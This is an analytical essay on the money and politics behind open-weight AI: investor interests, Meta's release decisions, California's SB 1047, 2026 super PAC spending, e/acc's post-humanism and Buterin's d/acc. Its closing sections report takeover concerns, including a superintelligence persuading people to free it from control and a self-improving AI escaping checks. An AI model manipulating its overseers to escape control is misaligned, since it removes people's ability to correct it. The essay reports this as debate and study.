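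a16z's interest in *open* AI is less straightforward because it owns stakes in both closed and open developers. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes the firm as an investor in OpenAI. In December 2023, it also led a funding round of about €385 million for Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. Casado told the Senate forum that same month that open models were safe.

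But a16z has also backed many companies that build products on other developers' models. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) names the coding startup Cursor as one of a16z's investments. Suppose a startup charges $20 a month for a coding assistant and pays $12 to the company whose model it uses. If competition from open models halves that price, the startup's margin rises from $8 to $14. An investor in such companies has a good reason to want cheap models, even if it also owns a small part of OpenAI.

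The firm doesn't hide these interests. *Ben Horowitz*, an a16z podcast episode (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), covers the danger of a few laboratories dominating AI, and in it Horowitz argues that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition. The episode's page links to a list of the firm's investments, although some companies have not given the firm permission to name them.

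Andreessen also joined the board of Meta, then called Facebook, in 2008, and was still a director when he published the Manifesto. Meta was then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, so it would have benefited from his proposal that open source face no regulatory barriers. But Axios pointed out that Meta also employed many people in "trust and safety", which the Manifesto lists among its enemies.

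Verdon has a financial interest in hardware through his company, Extropic, which Lonsdale describes in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* as a "thermal computing" startup. Ordinary chips suppress the random jostling of electrons so that the same calculation always gives the same answer. Extropic's chips use that randomness to produce the many samples from probability distributions that some AI models need. In October 2025 the company claimed that its design could generate simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy used by a conventional graphics chip. The figure came largely from simulations and small images, so it is weak evidence of how the chips would perform on a large language model.

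Extropic raised $14.1 million in 2023, a tiny amount for the industry. It would gain from an AI boom, and Verdon's public role probably helps it attract attention and staff. But a physicist who believed that civilisation should use energy to produce as much intelligence as possible might well start a company like this, so his philosophy could have led to the business rather than the reverse.

Citation Needed finds it suspicious that Silicon Valley's philosophies always suit people who are getting very rich. The suspicion is reasonable, but people also choose careers that match their beliefs, which would produce the same pattern. A better test is whether advocates keep to a position when it costs them money. Andreessen did so in June 2023, when he wrote that startups should receive no government help. By 2026 his firm was asking the state to fund open models and provide computing power, which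 fits its financial interests better than his original principle.

### Why a company gives away a costly model

Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of chip time. At the roughly $2 an hour it cost to rent such chips, that comes to about $60 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments. A company can still profit in several ways from giving such a model away.

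One reason for a company to give away an AI model is to make a complement of its main product cheaper. Complements are goods that people use together, such as printers and ink. Demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, and the programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2002 that this was why large technology companies paid to develop free software. Suppose a hospital is willing to spend $1 million on an AI system that reads medical records. If the model costs $400,000, at most $600,000 is left for the computers to run it. If the model is free, a seller of computers can compete for the whole $1 million.

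A company may also want to avoid depending on a rival. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue in 2022, more than 150 times the cost of the training run. If OpenAI or Google controlled the only good models, that company could similarly charge Meta more or restrict its products. An open model makes this less likely, because Meta can keep running it whatever a rival decides.

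Free models also win over developers. Engineers outside the company that released them find ways to run them faster, write tools for them and learn to use them, and the company can adopt the improvements and hire the engineers. Companies that sell computing power gain as well. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and rents out computers that customers can run them on.

All these reasons are strongest for a company that doesn't sell access to its models. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their revenue by selling access, so a free copy of either company's best model would compete directly with its main product.

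### Meta's changes of course

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave most of these business reasons himself in a July 2024 letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He said that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build, and that Meta must not become locked into a competitor's closed system. He expected the industry to save Meta money by improving Llama, as it had when Meta shared its data centre designs. He also said that openness would not hurt Meta as it would hurt OpenAI, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

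Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that open models would spread power more widely, give more people the benefits of AI, and be safer because outsiders could examine them. But even then, the Llama licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which mainly affected Meta's largest rivals. Zuckerberg had also told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model became capable of something too dangerous to share.

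In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had just spent billions of dollars on a stake in Scale AI, which supplied training data, and had hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg urged the government to lower the barriers to open models.

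These changes suggest that Meta treated openness as a strategy, not a fixed principle. The public benefits Zuckerberg described in 2024 still existed two years later, but Meta had spent far more on research and had more to lose by giving the results to competitors. The return to open weights with Muse Glimmer fits this explanation, since a company can win developers with one model while keeping another to itself.

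Safety could also explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed, since Zuckerberg had said beforehand that safety concerns might lead him to withhold a model. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a company's most capable model tends to be both its most valuable and its most dangerous. If Meta kept an older model closed even after others had released the weights of equally capable ones, that would suggest safety was not its only reason, because releasing the model would by then add little danger.

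### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips that run AI, so it profits whichever developer has the best model. But it has a particular reason to favour open models, because it gains many more customers if thousands of companies run their own. If everyone instead rents access from three or four laboratories, those laboratories can bargain for lower prices and may design their own chips, as Google already does.

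In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, almost three times the site's 2023 valuation. The purchase makes sense as a way to maintain the supply of free models. Nvidia promised to keep the site open, which serves its own interests for now because the site would help sell fewer chips if it drove developers away.

It also gives one company influence over two parts of the open ecosystem. Many people use Hugging Face's software to run models on chips from AMD and other rivals of Nvidia. Nvidia could make its own chips slightly easier to use with that software than its rivals' chips, without closing anything or removing any models. People who support open AI because they distrust concentrated power therefore have reason to be concerned, even if every model on the site remains free.

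Nvidia can gain from both American and Chinese open models, so its interests don't always match a16z's argument that American open models will keep the United States ahead of China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 officials had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which makes Qwen. None had been delivered by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China.

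### Little Tech and California's SB 1047

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) brought their firm openly into politics with *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they call "Little Tech", and warned that large companies seek regulatory capture, using the law to keep out new competitors. They promised to support politicians who help Little Tech and oppose those who don't, regardless of party or their other views. Later in July 2024, they announced that they would back Donald Trump for president.

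Few startups can afford lobbyists, so they need somebody to speak for them. But a16z's politics would also help companies too large to be called "Little Tech". OpenAI is one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and Andreessen was a director of Meta. A rule that binds only companies like those could help the startups that compete with them.

This was the main dispute over SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

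Opponents argued, with some justification, that the bill would discourage open release. A developer cannot shut down a copy of its model on a stranger's computer. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown rule to copies that the developer controls. But a developer could still have been liable if somebody made cheap changes to its open model and used it to cause a disaster. That risk might have led Meta to withhold a model, which would have hurt startups that relied on free weights, even though the bill did not cover them.

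Financial interest did not reliably predict who supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it alongside a16z, although Andreessen had predicted that large companies would use such laws to shut out startups. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his company, xAI.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. a16z's campaign against the bill is well documented, but its effect on his decision is only presumed. Larger companies and several members of Congress from his own party had also opposed the bill. His stated reason was also quite different from the firm's. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and might give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this is an argument for regulating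 more of Little Tech. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The White House and open models

The movement's allies were more successful in Washington. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models, arguing that startups and universities need them and that American ones could become global standards. It let developers choose between open and closed release, and proposed easier access to computing power for researchers and small companies. These measures were close to what a16z had asked for.

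The firm had access to the people who wrote the policy. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, was a White House adviser on AI, and Andreessen said he spent about half his time at Trump's Florida residence in the weeks after the 2024 election. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project, Johnston (2026) treats the appointment of former partners as part of the firm's campaign to write the rules for AI.

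Access does not prove influence, though, and the government might well have supported open weights without a16z's help. Universities, Nvidia and many software companies also wanted it to support open models. In 2024, the Commerce Department under President Biden, whom Andreessen opposed, had already advised against restricting them.

There is even less evidence that e/acc as a movement influenced policy. The plan shares its enthusiasm for building quickly, but its reasons are competition with China and economic growth, which matter to many people who have never heard of e/acc. Political success has not always brought accelerationists what they wanted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that they seriously damaged their own cause by supporting Trump.

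### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would have $100 million, support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. The network followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily in 2024.

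Reuters reports donations of a combined $50 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife. All the money the main committee raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from a16z and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Their political giving went well beyond AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the two founders' contributions for the election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

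The donors could plausibly profit from a donation of $50 million. If a16z keeps a fifth of the profits on its investments, friendlier laws would have to raise those profits by $250 million for it to recover the money, which is less than 2 percent of the $15 billion it raised in January. This doesn't show that the donors gave in order to profit.

Anthropic has backed the other side, giving at least $40 million to Public First Action, which is linked to Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First.

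The table compares the two networks in the November 2026 elections. The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules for AI |
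| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives lower totals, with $27.9 million for groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million for those that wanted more regulation. It includes only spending that committees had reported to the federal election authority as independent support or opposition by 6 November. In both counts, supporters of regulation spent more, so accelerationist money did not simply drown them out.

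Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate is not good evidence of influence either. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of its general-election money went to safe seats, where candidates would probably have won anyway. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

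Its best-known victory was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law regulating developers of the most advanced models. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district and came second in the Democratic primary in June. About 42 percent of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries went to this contest. The money may have kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

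The network's advertisements are poor evidence of what voters think of AI, because they often did not mention it. The Los Angeles Times reported that they would be about subjects such as jobs and immigration instead. This approach had worked for the cryptocurrency industry, but it gives the winners no particular mandate to deregulate AI, and some of them don't want to. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom the network supported heavily, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida after the network spent more than $2 million to support him, favoured state regulation.

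Some donors also lost enthusiasm. Brockman withdrew a promised second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million.

The spending could still help to block laws, which is easier than passing them. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The 41 senators needed to stop a bill don't have to agree on an alternative, and a few members grateful for the network's support might be enough to weaken the bill.

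### The attempts to override state laws

Leading the Future's main aim is federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The best argument for it is that differing state laws are hardest on small companies. The trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025 alone. If adapting a product to each state's rules cost $50,000, selling it in all 50 states would cost $2.5 million, which is trivial for Google but could ruin a startup. Some rules also conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, complained of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it.

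But this argument supports a single set of rules, which could be strict or lenient. If Congress cancels state laws without replacing them, companies get less regulation as well as consistency. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects even to a temporary freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a series of attempts, most of which failed:

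- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026 two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding certain duties for developers of the largest models, including audits and incident reports.
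- On 19 November, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed to let states keep stronger protections.

Trahan's version sets a federal minimum and lets states adopt stricter rules, which companies wanted the federal law to prevent. A startup might therefore still face stricter rules in some states than in others. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the industry's preferred version now looks less likely to pass.

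The executive order had some effect on the states. The Justice Department and xAI both challenged Colorado's AI law in court, and Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's politicians may have had other reasons to change the law, since businesses had complained about the original for two years.

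Johnston claims that a16z successfully pushed for the order. The firm's support for pre-emption and its access to the White House are both documented, but neither shows how much it influenced the order. Other technology companies wanted pre-emption, as did David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. The Senate vote also suggests that the industry's spending does not always get it what it wants.

### Whether self-interest serves the public

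Andreessen's answer to the charge that techno-optimists stand to profit is that markets work even when people are not well intentioned. In the Manifesto he quotes Adam Smith's remark that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. By this argument, investors' motives don't matter much if they profit by selling people things they want. Nordhaus estimates that most of the benefit goes to other people anyway.

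Waymo, in which a16z invested, is a good example for him. Its cars appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do, and that benefits pedestrians whether or not a16z made money from it.

The defence fails when a product harms people who took no part in the sale. Johnston surveyed 18 a16z investments that he considered the firm's most notorious, so his survey does not show what is typical of its portfolio. One was a site that hosted thousands of AI models for making fake images of real people, and he reports that 96 percent of these targeted identifiable women. The site and its users both got what they wanted, but the women had not agreed to any of it and could not protect themselves by choosing a different product.

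Investors may also find it profitable to take large risks with other people's safety. Shareholders keep their full share of the profits if all goes well, but if the company causes a disaster, they normally lose no more than they invested, even if the damage is greater.

Smith's argument about the baker does not extend to lobbying either, because a donor may get richer by helping to pass a bad law, whereas a baker who sells bad bread loses customers. Smith himself warned in the same book, *The Wealth of Nations*, that people should listen to any new law proposed by merchants and manufacturers "with great precaution", because their interests are never exactly the same as the public's. He thought they generally wanted to reduce competition, and Andreessen fears the same of the large AI companies.

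### Closed developers who favour regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic could also gain from rules that made open release difficult, because open-weight models compete with their main product at a small fraction of the price. Reuters reports that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes higher future profits especially valuable to their present owners. They could benefit without asking for a ban, since expensive testing or licensing could have a similar effect if smaller developers also had to pay for it.

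But regulation would also cost closed developers money, since it could delay their products or force them to change how their models behave. That may be why they have not acted as a group. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for mandatory national rules in 2026, while its president was a major donor to a network that fights restrictive rules. OpenAI says he gave the money in a personal capacity. Anthropic has spent more consistently in favour of regulation, and Amodei has called federal pre-emption of state rules "too blunt", although a single national law would be simpler for his company to follow.

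Leading the Future and Public First agree on more than their advertisements suggest. An article on Rep. Lieu's office website reports that both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They disagree most over how far a federal law should override state laws.

A rule that treats all developers alike can still affect them differently. Suppose the law requires every capable model to pass a test for dangerous abilities before release, and a model fails. A closed developer might pass on the second attempt by adding filters to its service and watching for misuse. An open developer can't rely on either, because users can remove the filters and run the model in private. It may have to retrain the model or keep the weights to itself. Such a rule would give closed developers a commercial advantage, but it would be stricter on open models for a good reason, since nobody can withdraw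 them if the test missed a dangerous ability.

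## Why some advocates of open AI keep their distance

Many people who build open models work at nonprofit laboratories and universities, or write free software in their spare time. They aren't raising investment funds or selling chips, and their reasons for wanting openness have little to do with speeding up AI development. Some have criticised e/acc by name. Others never mention it and argue on different grounds, which is weaker evidence of a split, because people can ignore a movement without objecting to it.

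### Post-humanism in e/acc

Beff Jezos and bayeslord distinguish e/acc from transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings with technology. They write that "parts of e/acc", including Beff, are post-humanist. They argue that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, that civilisation must reach it to keep growing, and that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to get there. They consider working directly on the technology for this move one of the best ways to speed up civilisation's growth.

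In support, they expect people will one day see attachment to the human form much as we now see the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They also argue that if every ancestral species had feared the species that branched off from it, humans would never have evolved.

Neither comparison is convincing. Geocentrism was a mistake about where the planets are, which astronomers corrected by observation, but someone who wants her grandchildren to be human has no factual mistake to correct. Our ancestor *Homo erectus* is extinct. Its descendants can be glad that it branched, but its own members would have had little reason to hurry the process, had they been able to think about it.

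Still, someone can have no allegiance to biology without wanting people to die. A post-humanist might hope that people will copy their minds onto computers or live alongside conscious machines. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon this way, calling it disingenuous to say that he would accept an AI that killed everyone. The commenter says Verdon does not expect that outcome, because a world with less consciousness would have less value.

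This second-hand defence offers people only limited protection. By Verdon's standard, it would be wrong for AI to kill 8 billion people and leave nothing conscious in their place. But replacing them with 80 billion conscious machines would increase the amount of consciousness, so it would be acceptable by a standard based only on that amount. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets alone will make AI serve people. Someone who believes they will has less reason to worry about AI replacing people.

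It is also hard to tell which position Verdon holds. He has said he supports aligning AI with human welfare, which is hard to reconcile with indifference about whether humans remain. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* complains that he appears to be several people in one debate. It credits him with some excellent questions but criticizes him for not fully owning or disowning each of his positions and for relying too much on physics metaphors.

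In *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, Shapira interviewed a prominent accelerationist known as Lumpenspace, who gives a 30 percent chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and is fine with that. He claims only that a superintelligence would not have boring goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips, and not that it would be moral. This is not much of a safeguard, because what bores a person may not bore a machine. Lumpenspace speaks for himself and not for e/acc, but his view shows why an advocate of open AI might want to avoid the accelerationist label. Many people want open models so that the public has more control over AI, and the public would have no control if AI superseded humanity.

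### Nick Land and Filippo Marinetti

Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until 1998, is the best-known source of accelerationism. He described capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence that uses people to assemble itself and will eventually no longer need them. His 1994 text "Meltdown" describes a "technocapital singularity" that captures the Earth, and says that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Land did not think anyone could prevent this, and he wrote about it with more relish than regret. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also use the phrase "technocapital singularity", for the limit they want to reach sooner. In a footnote, they credit Land with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

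Accelerationism has no fixed politics. In 2013 the left-wing writers Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued for speeding up technology to get beyond capitalism. Land moved to the right. His 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" builds on the work of the blogger Curtis Yarvin and argues that democracy destroys freedom. It favours states run like companies, whose residents can leave but not vote, and takes seriously claims about inherited racial differences that most geneticists reject.

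The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published the "Manifesto of Futurism" in 1909. He celebrated speed, machines and danger, called war "the world's only hygiene", and promised to destroy museums and fight feminism. In 1919 he stood for parliament alongside Mussolini, and he later supported the Fascist regime.

Andreessen includes Nick Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti among his patron saints, and tells readers that they will become techno-optimists if they read the work of the people on the list. Land's work includes "The Dark Enlightenment", which attacks democratic government. Andreessen also adapts Marinetti's statement that poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

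Honouring Marinetti and borrowing from Land do not make the Manifesto a fascist text. Andreessen's list also includes Bertrand Russell, who went to prison for opposing the First World War, so Andreessen plainly does not agree with everyone he honours. He wants liberal democracies to be strong, and he reverses the meaning of Land's machine by insisting that it works for people. Verdon and bayeslord could also reply that using one of Land's ideas does not commit them to his politics, although their archipelago of "network states" competing for members resembles Land's preference for leaving over voting. Still, someone who supports open AI because they want power to be more democratic has an understandable reason not to associate themselves with Land.

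### Who has objected, and to what

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, explained his motives in an October 2024 Interconnects essay, *Why I build open language models*. The essay doesn't mention e/acc, though Lambert does want to accelerate the science of language models so that academics and regulators can keep up with the companies racing to sell them.

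He writes that outside Meta, the deepest motive for open-source AI is fear of AI development going wrong. He worries less about malicious people than about negligent companies, which he believes released social networks and recommendation systems without enough oversight. His idea of a good future comes partly from an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, whose company keeps its models closed. He also thinks image generators probably need narrow regulation. An e/acc supporter could agree with him about concentrated power but would not share the rest of his reasoning.

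Lambert is also wary of corporate openness. He called Meta's strategy right for the company but warned that Meta might stop releasing models at any time. Eighteen months later, Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

Some researchers at Hugging Face hold views that are hard to reconcile with e/acc, though they did not present them as a reply to it. In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people grow as people give agents more control. Luccioni has also spent years measuring how much energy AI uses. She treats this energy use as a drawback, whereas supporters of e/acc see it as a sign of progress.

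Connor Leahy, the other speaker in Verdon's debate, co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released some of the first large open models. In 2021 he defended such a release by arguing that safety researchers without company funding needed a model to study. He now rejects e/acc outright, but he has also turned against the open release of the most powerful models, so his views are weak evidence that supporters of open release are split over e/acc.

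The clearest criticisms that name e/acc come from two advocates of openness in other fields. One is Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has long campaigned for open science. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) says he dislikes "e/acc's techno-capitalism" because it is totalising, an attempt to settle everything with one simple principle. He has the same complaint about Marxism-Leninism. He does not object to post-humanism itself. He expects several kinds of posthumanity to emerge, probably this century, and wants people to avoid ruining the transition.

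Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, an open-source network that records transactions without a company in charge. He rejects e/acc's indifference to which technologies people speed up, and offers his own programme, d/acc, instead. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), the essay introducing d/acc, he also tries to win over e/acc's supporters by telling them they can think of d/acc as "a subspecies of e/acc", but a much more selective and intentional one. He makes similar appeals to followers of other philosophies.

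Some open-source developers, including Verdon, call themselves effective accelerationists. At Google he helped create TensorFlow Quantum, a free library for machine learning on quantum computers, and Extropic has published free software that simulates its chips. Other supporters of open models share the movement's suspicions but don't necessarily use the label. Astral Codex Ten reports that some of them suspect AI safety advocates and effective altruists of being behind the opposition to open weights, although nobody has admitted to leading it.

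These few essays by prominent people are weak evidence of a wider split. Nobody seems to have surveyed the many thousands of developers who share models on Hugging Face, and most of them may have no opinion of e/acc.

### The case for openness without acceleration

Scientists want open models because they need to repeat one another's experiments. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 language models, along with their training data, the order in which it was used, and 154 copies of each model saved at different stages of training. Stella Biderman and her colleagues used Pythia for two experiments that nobody could have done with only the weights of a finished model. They tested whether a model is more likely to memorise passages that appear late in training, and found that the order made little difference. They also retrained some of the models with feminine pronouns in place of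 masculine ones in the last part of the data, which reduced gender bias on the tests they used.

Lambert works on this kind of openness. He describes the Olmo models as research infrastructure and says much of his job is dull but necessary documentation. According to Turing Post, he doesn't believe open models will ever catch up with closed ones, but expects them to drive the next ten years of AI research because they allow exploration that companies cannot easily support. Being a few months behind closed models matters much less if the aim is exploration.

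A reader of Interconnects who had used Olmo in research made a good argument for releasing the data and code as well. Once Meta has released Llama, a criminal gains almost nothing from Olmo, while a scientist gains a great deal. The same reader corrected Lambert's claim that many of the feared risks of open models "have been disproven", pointing out that the paper he cited showed only that nobody had yet proved them. AISI has since measured hacking ability in open models, which makes Lambert's confidence look premature.

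Outside scrutiny is another reason. On 31 October 2023, two weeks after the Manifesto, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its early signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They accepted that people can misuse open models but pointed out that people can misuse closed ones too. They argued that public access helps independent researchers find harms and regulators monitor large systems. Lambert similarly argues that regulators who have a model's weights do not have to depend on the access its developer arranges.

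Like Andreessen, the Mozilla statement warned that rushed regulation could concentrate power. But its signatories valued openness as a way to make AI safer and its makers more accountable, whereas Andreessen had just listed "trust and safety" among his enemies.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, focused on who would hold power in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment", his July 2023 reply to proposals that governments license the developers of the most capable models. He argued that governments and licensed companies would then have the full models, while everyone else would have a restricted service or nothing. He thought this advantage would grow as AI became more powerful, giving ruthless people more reason to seize it. He favoured regulating what people do with AI instead of who may develop it, and he asked for humility and wide consultation because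 nobody knew how the technology would turn out.

Howard's argument and the argument for caution both get stronger as AI gets more capable. Two people who agree about how powerful AI will be can therefore still disagree about openness, depending on whether they mainly fear a tyrant with sole control of it or many people who can each cause a disaster.

Open models also give people local control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep its patients' records in the building. This is easiest with small models. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop, while one the size of Kimi K3 needs a rack of specialised chips. Nielsen doubts that openness gives most people much control in practice. He could in principle change his open-source browser, but he uses it as it comes, because few people have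 the skill or time to do otherwise. This is a fair point, but people who cannot modify a program still benefit if they can choose among versions that others have modified.

Support for open models now extends well beyond e/acc and the research community. According to Astral Codex Ten, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and more than a hundred others have publicly backed the position of the July 2026 letter on open weights. Supporting open models does not require any particular philosophy, since OpenAI and a16z can both do so.

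None of these arguments depends on AI advancing quickly. If every laboratory stopped training larger models for ten years, scientists would still want to study the existing ones, hospitals would still want to run them privately, and Howard would still object to a few companies controlling them. A pause might even help people like Lambert, who are struggling to keep up. The risks of irreversible release would remain, because they depend on what a model can do and not on its supporters' views about acceleration.

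### Buterin's alternative

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* in reply to the Manifesto, about six weeks after it appeared. He agrees with much of what Andreessen says. His chart of life expectancy shows even the two world wars as small dips in an enormous rise, and he calls the harm from a ten-year delay to technology "incredibly high". But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He argues that investors who try only to maximise profit will not automatically choose the technologies that reliably make the world better, or those that can limit the damage others do.

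He calls his programme d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance before others. He would speed up technologies in four areas:

| Area | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | War and the collapse of supplies | Local sources of food and power, satellite internet |
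| Biological defence | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, vaccines |
| Cyber defence | Hacking and theft | Encryption, blockchains, software with mathematical proofs of security |
| Information defence | Lies and manipulation | User-written corrections on social media, prediction markets |

Buterin believes that defensive technologies make free societies easier to maintain, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. His main example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult but trade remained easy.

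He reached part of this view through an experiment in paying for public goods. Under a method called quadratic funding, donors choose projects and a common pool adds money according to how many people gave. In its simplest form, the total for a project is:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets only $100. The formula doesn't let people oppose a project they think does harm, so in principle it would fund both sides of a war. After some Twitter influencers collected large sums in one round, Buterin proposed that participants could also pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at deciding whom to punish. Defensive technology reduces the need for such decisions, because a good air filter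 makes a person safer from a virus whether or not everyone agrees on who was to blame for it.

### How Buterin treats existential risk

Many supporters of e/acc regard AI as one more technology, but Buterin calls it a new type of mind that could overtake people and become the dominant species on Earth. He has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 10 percent. He admits that any extinction scenario with many steps is speculative, but he has other fears that don't depend on one. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people can refuse. Buterin fears that a dictator could replace them with robot soldiers and AI surveillance.

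Buterin also worries about a future in which people survive as pets. To show how hard it might be to keep control, he asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Most adults could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set them free, and a superintelligence might do the same to us. Nielsen finds the argument plausible but too quick, since chess computers are far better than people at chess and have shown no sign of taking over the world championship. But a chess computer has no means of persuading anyone, so the comparison is reassuring only about systems that narrow.

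Buterin prefers a future in which people merge with AI, for example through devices that connect brains to computers. He wants open-source developers to lead this work because he does not trust venture capital funds or closed companies with equipment that can read and write people's thoughts. He therefore does not object in principle to leaving ordinary biology behind, and his disagreement with post-humanism is about who remains in charge.

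### Where d/acc and e/acc conflict

Supporters of e/acc expect many competing AIs to keep one another in check. Buterin, who strongly favours decentralisation, would like this to work but doubts that it will. He has spent years trying to stop any one group from dominating Ethereum and has found the balance hard to maintain. Many markets also turn into monopolies. An AI that could improve itself might quickly pull ahead of the rest, and once AIs were more powerful than people, nothing could restore the balance. If he is right, open release could spread AI widely for some years and still end with one system in control.

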